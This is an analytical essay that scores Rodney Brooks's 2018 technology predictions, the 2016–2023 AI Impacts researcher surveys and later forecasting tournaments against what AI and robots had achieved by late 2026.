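On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about cars, AI and robots, and space travel. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. He did this to make it harder for himself to replace missed dates with new ones, as Elon Musk did with self-driving Teslas. Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, so he knew both robot research and the business of selling robots.

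Brooks based his dates on how far each technology had progressed. If nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, he assumed it was a long way off, even if physics allowed it. If only prototypes existed, he still put it far in the future. If companies were already selling versions in large numbers and only had to improve them, he thought it might come fairly soon.

### NET, BY and NIML

Brooks used three labels. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2027" means by 2027, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. Some predictions give a window, with both a NET and a BY date.

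A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction fails only if the event comes early, and passes if it comes on time, decades late or never. Brooks predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%, so he marked the prediction correct. Someone who had said "no earlier than 2060" would have earned the same mark. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his predictions.

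Only one of his 18 predictions about cars has a BY date. He expected that between 2027 and 2031 a major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area. By mid-2026 he thought no city, except perhaps Singapore, had even considered it.

Brooks partly corrects for this weakness, since he may re-mark a correct NET prediction as too optimistic if the event still hasn't happened years later (Brooks, 2023). By 2023 he had done this for a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars (NET 2021). At that point he counted 14 dates as correct and one, about venture capitalists, as too pessimistic.

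The NET dates were still informative in 2018, because they contradicted what car companies were promising. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars, collected in 2017, mostly from executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

### Six predictions

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Situation in late 2026 | Brooks's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
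| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo is in about 15 | Correct, marked early |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this | Neither right nor wrong |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Not available | Open |
| A robot that can move around almost any US home | Lab demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration that Brooks accepts | First date correct, others open |
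| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | Lab demonstration NET 2025, deployment NET 2028 | No demonstration that Brooks accepts | Both correct, the second marked early |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models | Correct |

The 50-city prediction looks likely to hold. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) made it easier to prove wrong by agreeing to count cars that get remote help, though not cars with a safety driver in the front. He expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten during 2026 and did not expect it to reach 50 a year later. Waymo added about ten cities in 2026, more than he expected, but it would still have to open in about 35 more by the end of 2027 to reach 50.

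Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would operate in ten cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo passed ten in 2026. But he had also specified that people would drive the same cars at other times, which he now thinks is unlikely before 2050.

Brooks reported in January 2026 that suction grippers had become much better at picking items from jumbled piles, while hands with fingers had improved very slowly. His prediction that dexterous robot hands would be generally available has a BY date, so a late arrival could prove it wrong. But he never defined "dexterous" or "generally available", so people will probably disagree about when the prediction has come true.

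Readers have already disagreed about the home robot prediction. Brooks excludes small four-legged robots that scramble over obstacles, because they are unsafe around children and cannot do anything else useful. In calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the technology site Hacker News, a reader called bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering", since neither condition appears in the 2018 prediction. Another reader replied that such robots charge through clutter without recognising what they are stepping on. Bhelkey is right about the wording, and a laboratory demonstration would not need to be safe for children. But the prediction requires a robot that can cope with "just about any US home", and nobody in the discussion pointed to one that had shown it could.

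To deliver parcels, a robot would have to get out of a van, climb stairs it had never seen and perhaps open an unfamiliar drop box. In 2019, a carmaker and a maker of humanoid robots made a film of a robot carrying a package up three steps to a front door. Brooks thinks robots are not much closer to doing even that in reality. He does not count food-delivery robots, because people load and unload them and a remote operator can take over. He now doubts anyone will deploy a parcel robot this decade.

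In 2018 Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would be something researchers had already published papers about. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind large language models, had come out in June 2017, and ChatGPT made such models famous in late 2022. The prediction looks at first like his most impressive success, but Brooks admits that he had no idea language models would be the answer and was lucky with the date. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, he named a different candidate, "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with older symbol-based methods, and wrote that language models "may find a niche".

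Brooks predicted something beyond deep learning, but large language models are deep neural networks. In January 2022 he noted that all the candidates so far came out of deep learning and concluded that there was "still no completely new" big thing. By that standard, language models should not have counted either. He read "beyond deep learning" loosely here but reads "driverless" strictly when he judges Waymo, and both choices improve his score.

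### Has Waymo already met the 2032 prediction?

Brooks (2025) conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest, eight years ahead of his date. He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than mark himself wrong. It covers events that seem to have happened, although companies delivered something different from what they had promised. In his view, they had promised cars that needed no human input once given a destination, but Waymo's cars sometimes get advice from remote staff.

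His 2018 post gives little support for this objection, because it never mentions remote operators. It describes the empty Waymo cars that had begun driving around Phoenix a few weeks earlier, and repeats a joke that they were the first "driverless driverless cars", since earlier ones had staff in the front seats. "Driverless" there seems to mean that nobody is in the driver's seat. Waymo also now meets the three conditions Brooks set in May 2019 for a truly autonomous taxi: no human safety driver, passengers from the general public who choose the destination and pay, and ordinary streets shared with human drivers.

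Brooks had set the condition about remote operators before Waymo succeeded. *Predictions Scorecard 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) reprints a comment from January 2019 saying that a driverless taxi has no human driver in it "or even operating it remotely". At that time every such service still had safety drivers on board.

Even this definition does not clearly exclude Waymo, because advising a car is different from operating it. Waymo told Los Angeles Times columnist Hiltzik (2026) that its staff cannot drive a car remotely. The 2021 edition of the SAE standard also distinguishes advising from operating and allows a Level 4 car to receive remote advice, so Brooks is wrong that Level 4 rules out such help.

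Brooks has also changed his mind about how much human help a car can get and still count as driverless. He called his 2022 Cruise rides in San Francisco "truly driverless", then withdrew this after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. Responding to new evidence was reasonable, but he has never said how rare the interventions would have to be.

The early argument about how often robotaxis needed help relied on poor data. Bhelkey first cited about 10,000 miles between Waymo's "disengagements" in California. Another reader pointed out that this counts only cases where a car returns to manual control, not requests for advice. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed robotaxis needed help every few miles. California's later figure was about one stop every 200 miles, which is far less often, though cars may also ask for advice without stopping.

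Bhelkey said he would side with Brooks if Waymo needed help every 10 to 20 minutes. At 20 miles an hour, 200 miles takes ten hours. Waymo's cars in California average less than one such stop a day each, so one helper can serve many cars. Brooks cares about remote help mainly because paying staff cuts into the money a driverless taxi saves by not having a driver.

Rare failures can still show what a car cannot do alone. In November 2025 an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past a FedEx truck on the steep street outside Brooks's house. The truck's driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out into the car's path. Brooks had to walk towards the car three times to make it back away. It eventually turned round, and he inferred that a remote worker had told it to. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round at once.

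Brooks has a better case on pick-up points. He wrote in 2018 that the service should match what Uber and Lyft already offered, but Waymo's software chooses where to stop and rarely drops him at his door. However, Waymo is well past an easier milestone on his list, a taxi that used only marked stops, like a bus.

Brooks's strongest defence, which he seldom uses when scoring this prediction, is that his 2018 post said all the milestones for cars were about "viable sustainable businesses" whose owners were "actually making money". In January 2026 he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, but that figure doesn't show a profit, and the company had recently raised $5.6 billion to expand. NET 2032 was about eight years too pessimistic as a forecast of what ride a customer could buy, but it could still be right as a forecast of a profitable business.

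### "A little too optimistic"

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well, "though overall I was a little too optimistic". Later that year he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one in a laboratory. He evidently thinks of many of these dates as estimates of when something would happen, since slow progress can only make a literal "no earlier than" (NET) prediction safer.

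If readers also treat the NET dates as estimates, Brooks was too optimistic about robots that do physical work in homes and too pessimistic about taxis that drive themselves with occasional advice. This reading is more useful than a long list of predictions marked correct, and it fits his own verdict fairly well.

In mid-2026 Brooks marked seven predictions early. He marked the six with NET dates of 2027 or 2028 as correct. One of these was for a robot that could help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. Brooks said no robot could reliably do even one of these tasks. The seventh prediction, the only one with a BY date, was that space tourists would be making short suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. He admitted that it had been too optimistic. Nineteen of his 2018 predictions remain open. None is due before 2030, and five are labelled NIML.

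### Predictions for 2036

In March 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the period up to 1 January 2036. On humanoids, he expects the dexterity of robots in regular use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands". He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to stand near, unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical system.

Companies train robot hands largely on visual data, which Brooks thinks leaves out the forces that people feel and control when they handle things. He attributes the safety problem to balance. Industrial robots need an emergency button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking robot without power may fall on somebody. Lighter robots do less damage when they fall, but they can't carry much or support an elderly person.

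Brooks knows the subject unusually well. He began building humanoids in 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of robots with a humanlike upper body. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots for warehouses, where humanoid makers want to sell theirs. The trial at Mercedes-Benz in 2026 showed that humanoids can learn to pick known metal parts quickly, but it tested far less than the full range of a human hand. "Pathetic" is too vague to score in 2036 unless robot hands are still obviously bad or have become as good as human ones.

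Brooks predicts that Waymo and Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and that the key measure will be how often humans have to intervene. "No one else matters", he wrote. He thinks that if both fail, other companies will find it nearly impossible to raise enough money to continue. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. Tesla opened rides without safety monitors to the public that month, but its service is still far smaller than Waymo's. His prediction will clearly have failed if Tesla or a newcomer is running one of the country's main robotaxi services by 2036.

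## The 2016 survey of AI researchers, ten years later

Unlike Brooks, the 352 machine-learning researchers who answered a survey in May and June 2016 gave probabilities as well as dates. Their forecasts covered 32 narrow tasks, and most of their dates have now passed. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey with three colleagues. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers at NIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 21% responded.

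The tasks ranged from winning at poker to proving new theorems. Each person saw four, chosen at random, so only 24 to 52 people considered any one task. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A median for one task under one wording may therefore be based on only a dozen people's answers.

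A task counts as "feasible" if a rich lab could build the system within a year, so a forecast can be right even if no such system exists by the forecast date. If a task became feasible in June 2026, a lab that started then could take until mid-2027 to demonstrate it.

AI Impacts lists the medians for all 32 tasks. For 28 of the tasks, researchers asked for dates gave a median of ten years or less until AI would have an even chance of doing the task, so those dates had arrived by the summer of 2026. The exceptions were translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual text (20 years), writing a bestseller (30), matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition (35) and proving theorems fit for top journals (50). Fifteen of the 28 medians are exactly ten years, which suggests that many people picked a round number.

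### Levermore's score in 2023

Levermore (2023), in a post for the research group Rethink Priorities, checked the tasks about six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for building the systems, so he compared what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been met and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9.

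Eight tasks had passed the date by which the researchers gave machines even odds of doing them. Machines had done four of them: sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes, learning to sort long lists of numbers, answering simple factual questions and winning at poker. They had not done the other four, which were beating the best StarCraft 2 players, beating the best Angry Birds players, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry.

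Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. To get it, he rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and 50% within 10, he counted their forecast at 5.5 years as 10%. By this rule 24 tasks had a forecast of 10%, seven had 50% and one had 90%. The score can be rebuilt from his table:

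(19 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.81) / 32 ≈ 0.21

The six tasks with a penalty of 0.81 each had a 10% forecast, but AI achieved all of them. They were making a video of a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering two kinds of open question, and explaining a machine's moves in a game. Together they account for over 70% of the total penalty. Levermore warns that his rounding makes the researchers look more conservative than they were, and part of this penalty comes from that rounding.

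He also tested how the score would have changed if the researchers had been more or less optimistic. It would have been about 0.27 if every predicted date had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times sooner. This is decent evidence that the researchers had the overall pace about right up to 2023.

There is much less evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, but he did this only once. Under his rounding rule, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who knew that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen, but not which, could have given each one 31% and matched the researchers' score of 0.21. That is a demanding comparison, since nobody knew the total in advance, but it means that the researchers' ranking of the tasks had added little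 by 2023. This is because AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics, a pattern Levermore noticed.

### Fourteen tasks in December 2026

The table counts the median dates from mid-2016, using the answers of researchers who were asked for dates. "Doubtful" means the public evidence does not clearly satisfy the task's wording.

| Task | Even odds by | Evidence up to December 2026 | Verdict |
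|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | Pluribus beat elite professionals in July 2019 | Met on time |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players, seeing only the screen | 2021 | AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019 | Doubtful |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | End of 2021 | Robots fold many garments, but slowly | Not met |
| Do phone banking as well as human operators | 2022 | Banks have had mixed results with voice bots | Doubtful |
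| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | Language models do this for widely spoken languages | Met about on time |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history exam in March 2023 | Met on time |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2026 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 | Met 5 years early |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 | Met 4 years early |
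| Outscore professional testers on all Atari games | 2026 | Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 57 games in 2020 | Doubtful, probably met early |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | An AI song topped a country download chart in 2025 | Doubtful |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | Robots have built small structures | Not met |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | A humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 | Met on time |
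| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | AI systems did so in 2025 | Met about 25 years early |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | AI systems have proved famous open conjectures | Largely met, about 40 years early |

Adding translation, the essay, the race and the Putnam competition to Levermore's ten makes 14. Including the theorems would make 15, and the doubtful cases could add several more.

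Some of the doubtful tasks may remain undone because few people have tried them. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft players, but it got information about the game through a special interface as well as a view of the map. DeepMind then moved on to other work. A well-funded lab could perhaps have finished the task within a year, in which case the task would count as feasible. Angry Birds has attracted little effort beyond a small academic contest. The researchers gave it a 90% chance by 2022, but Levermore marked it unmet in 2023.

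Phone banking is doubtful for a different reason, which is that machines must do the job without annoying customers more than human staff do. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 jobs after a voice bot failed to reduce the workload as the bank had expected. Voice systems have improved since, but one that handles routine calls well can still fail on the unusual requests the task includes.

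AI has come close to producing a national Top 40 song but has not done so. "Walk My Walk", released under the name of an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads in November 2025. A song can top that chart with a few thousand sales, so this does not show that "Walk My Walk" could have reached the Top 40.

### Three tasks for robots

Only three of the 32 tasks require a robot body, and their outcomes were very different. One of them, beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres, looked hopeless for most of the decade. In April 2025 the fastest robot in a Beijing half-marathon for humanoids took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later a robot from the phone maker Honor, steering itself, finished the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace, 5 kilometres takes just under 12 minutes,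 while the fastest men need about 12 minutes and 50 seconds on the road.

The robot did not race elite runners over 5 kilometres, so a strict judge could say the milestone was not met. But it ran more than four times that distance through city streets, at a faster pace than any person has managed over 5 kilometres. The researchers had given even odds of reaching the milestone by a date two months after the run. Anyone judging the forecast in April 2025 would probably have called it much too optimistic.

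The researchers were most confident about laundry. They gave robots a 10% chance of folding it as well and as fast as a shop employee within 2 years, 50% within 5.5 years and 90% within 10. In 2010, six years before the survey, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, could already fold towels reliably, but it took nearly 25 minutes per towel. By 2022 a robot there could fold a crumpled garment in about two minutes, succeeding 93% of the time, whereas a practised shop assistant needs perhaps 15 seconds for a shirt.

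Folding robots have since learned to handle a wider range of clothes. In early 2026 the start-up Weave Robotics began supplying homes around San Francisco with a stationary robot that folds a load in 30 to 90 minutes, with remote staff correcting its mistakes. People could therefore buy a laundry-folding robot before any robot had met the survey's standard, which included folding as fast as a shop worker. Epoch AI's review found that robots are usually much slower than people, though a household may not mind if folding takes an hour while everyone is out.

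General household robots were also at an early stage. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. If NEO had not learned a chore, 1X planned to have an employee guide the robot remotely, using its cameras to see. Chores done this way would not count towards a forecast about what machines can do unaided, though the product could still be useful.

The Lego task is the furthest from being met. In 2025 the start-up Generalist showed robot arms copying a small structure that a person had just built from bricks. A large Lego set has thousands of pieces, some of them flexible or only a few millimetres across, and a robot must follow printed pictures through hundreds of steps without loosening the parts already in place. Epoch AI put assembling flat-pack furniture, which needs some of the same skills, in its lowest class.

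### Mathematics decades early

The Putnam is an annual exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with 12 problems worth 10 points each. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. Those questions had been public for almost a year. But in December a system from the start-up Axiom solved all 12 problems on the 2025 exam, though some took it longer than the six hours students get.

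Researchers who were asked in 2016 how likely this was within ten years said 5%. They gave the same chance to the theorem task, which requires a system to come up with publishable theorems and prove them, routinely and autonomously. By late 2026, AI systems had proved results good enough for the best journals. But people had posed most of those problems long before, so the evidence that AI can find good theorems to prove is weaker. The 2066 forecast was far too late, even if a strict judge would wait several more years for that evidence.

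The researchers had the order backwards. They expected robots to fold laundry about 30 years before machines matched the best Putnam entrants, and 45 years before machines could do research mathematics. The sample is small, with two mathematical tasks and three robotic ones, and one of the robotic tasks, the race, was not late. But the errors in mathematics are by far the largest in the survey.

Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, and respondents still expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. ChatGPT came out between these two surveys. In 2023, respondents who gave dates expected the bestseller about six years earlier than in 2022, but on average their date for the theorems did not change. When asked that year to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over, respondents most often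 named one in computer and mathematical work.

That survey also added the task of solving one problem from a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The combined forecast put this after 2047, even later than HLMI, the point at which machines outdo people at everything. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. Whether that strictly counts as completing the task depends on how much human input the proof involved.

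Respondents came closer on another new task, finding and patching a security flaw in widely used open-source software, but the date they forecast was still too late. They expected AI to do this within about ten years, though later than the 5-kilometre race. Two years later, Google DeepMind reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, with people reviewing each one.

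### The truck-driver forecast

Besides the 32 tasks, the 2016 survey asked about four occupations, including truck driver. The median researcher gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do that job better and more cheaply than people within 5 years, a 50% chance within 10 and a 90% chance within 20. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2027, which is now close.

Driverless trucks had only just begun carrying freight by 2026, and the industry experts McKinsey surveyed did not expect them to be viable until about 2032. The 2016 survey asked only about feasibility, but nobody has shown that a driverless truck is cheaper than one with a driver, and the survey's forecast will probably be several years too early. Researchers apparently noticed the slow progress, because the forecasts they made for trucks in 2022 and 2023 were later than those made in 2016.

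### What the wording did to the answers

In 2016, researchers who were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years were less confident than those who were asked for a date (first row below). Each researcher was randomly assigned one version of the question, so a difference of opinion between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

The same thing happened with many of the individual tasks, though not with truck driving:

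| Event | Median of those asked for dates | Median of those asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% within 40 years | 30% within 40 years |
| Fold laundry | 90% within 10 years | 55% within 10 years |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 50% within 10 years | 30% within 10 years |
| Write a bestseller | 10% within 10 years | 1% within 10 years |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice than they had | 50% within 8.5 years | 10% within 10 years |
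| Replace truck drivers | 50% within 10 years | 50% within 10 years |

AI Impacts described the effect as consistent, but Levermore checked ten of the tasks and found later forecasts under the probability wording for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two. Nobody has established the cause of the effect. People may assume an event will come fairly soon when asked for the date at which it has a 50% chance, but remember that it may not when asked for its probability.

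The ten-year answers to both wordings can now be compared with what happened. The median probabilities add up to about 13 tasks expected by mid-2026, while the answers from people asked for dates imply about 18, by Levermore's rounding rule. The strict count of 14 or 15 lies between them, but including the doubtful cases could put the total on either side of 18. Comparing single tasks is also inconclusive, since people asked for probabilities were closer on laundry and people asked for dates were closer on the race.

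A different change of wording had a far larger effect. Among people asked for probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, but it fell to 0.01% when the question was about machines that could do every occupation. The answers about AI research were also inconsistent. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task within 40 years, but thought it would take 50 years for machines to have the same chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job.

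The single date in a headline also depends on how the analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting curves to the answers and merging those curves both require judgement.

Suppose one researcher gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, and another gives it a 50% chance within 100. If each expects the yearly chance to stay constant until it arrives, their probabilities after *t* years are 1 − 2^(−*t*/10) and 1 − 2^(−*t*/100). The average of the two curves reaches 50% after about 26 years, but the average of the two dates is 55 years. The survey team averages the curves, which gives more weight to people who expect the milestone soon. Neither method is wrong, but readers who see only "2047" cannot tell how much the date depends on the choice of method.

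### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Baobao Zhang, a member of the 2016 team, led a survey of the same field in late 2019. It went to 2,652 authors, and 524 took part. Respondents gave even odds that by 2060 a machine could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker. This is a somewhat less demanding standard for human-level machines than the 2016 survey used.

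Zhang and her colleagues also asked some of the 2016 respondents their original HLMI question again. Their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but the results don't suggest that three years of rapid progress in deep learning had made these researchers expect HLMI sooner.

AI Impacts repeated its own survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023:

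| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in little more than a year. The 2022 survey closed about four months before ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 the team also invited authors from six publications and conferences instead of two, which could have changed the mix of opinion. But the HLMI dates for the original two venues and the four new ones differed by only about three months, so the shift seems to reflect a real change in what researchers believed.

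The forecast date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. These swings suggest that most respondents had no firm view. The team usually leaves answers about full automation out of its main date. *2022 ai expert survey results*, a forum post announcing the second round, describes its figure of 37 years to HLMI as "biasedly not including" them.

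Forecasts for individual tasks moved less. From 2022 to 2023, respondents moved 21 of 32 tasks earlier and 11 later, with an average change of one year. But of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the new surveys. Researchers therefore expected machines to beat people at everything sooner than they had in 2016, but expected most of these 18 tasks to be achieved later. Machines had not done some tasks, such as laundry, by the dates first forecast. The team also kept every old task, even if a machine might already have done it, and respondents unaware that a machine had done it would still have given a future date.

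People still rely on the 2023 figures, which are now three years old. Sarma and colleagues used the 2047 date in their April 2026 review. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that a fourth round took place in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". AI Impacts had apparently still not published them by December 2026, when those answers would also have been about two years old.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. The finding suggests concern about the pace of progress but provides no new date for HLMI.

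### Who chose to answer

Response rates were 15 to 21%, so the results could be misleading if the people who answered had unusual views. The survey team tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress" in 2023, and by paying respondents $50 that year. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

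The team also looked up public information about people who had not replied. In 2016, respondents had fewer citations on average than non-respondents (2,741 against 4,528) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Grace and colleagues call these differences small, which understates the citation gap. But among respondents, neither citations nor seniority predicted the date a person gave for HLMI, so the imbalance probably had little effect on the forecasts.

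Where respondents had studied mattered much more. In 2016, those with first degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. Respondents did not seem to realise how far apart they were, since more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher.

For the 2023 survey, the team compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would make the 2047 date only about a year earlier.

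Respondents were also less likely than non-respondents to work in industry, at 61% of the non-respondents' rate. This could matter because companies build the strongest systems and their staff may see results before anyone else. Most of the characteristics the team checked had no significant link with HLMI forecasts.

These checks rely on public records, which rarely show a person's opinion of AI. The best indirect evidence of respondents' opinions is that only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. That makes it unlikely that people with strong views about the date dominated the results, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had not studied the question closely.

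## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels since 2022

Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had given little thought to the dates they named, and nobody rewarded them for being right. Forecasting tournaments try to fix both problems. The organisers recruit people who know the subject or who have forecast other events well, ask for written reasons, and reward accuracy. They also publish detailed resolution criteria, which should reduce later disputes.

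### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The experts specialised in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

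By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
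| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. A forecast of 2.3% for this result gets a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1, although the experts thought the result nearly four times as likely.

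The four misses probably come from one mistake. Better language models led to all four results, so anyone who underestimated those models in 2022 was likely to get every row of the table wrong.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

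Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those. Assuming no change would have been a poor way to forecast AI test scores. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

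The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year in a survey by the website AI Digest. AI Digest recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter, so they were neither a random sample nor an expert panel. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

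Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
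| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than the ones from 2022, though they were made only a year ahead. People who forecast late also had an advantage. While the survey was open, results for OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Earlier forecasts were generally too low, and later ones were slightly too high.

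The largest error on a benchmark was 20 points, on Cybench. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The OSWorld forecast was 13 points too low, but OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from different versions of the test.

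The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure was out of date because its OpenAI component came from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling from the correct base would have given $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error.

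Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, so participants were slightly too cautious. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

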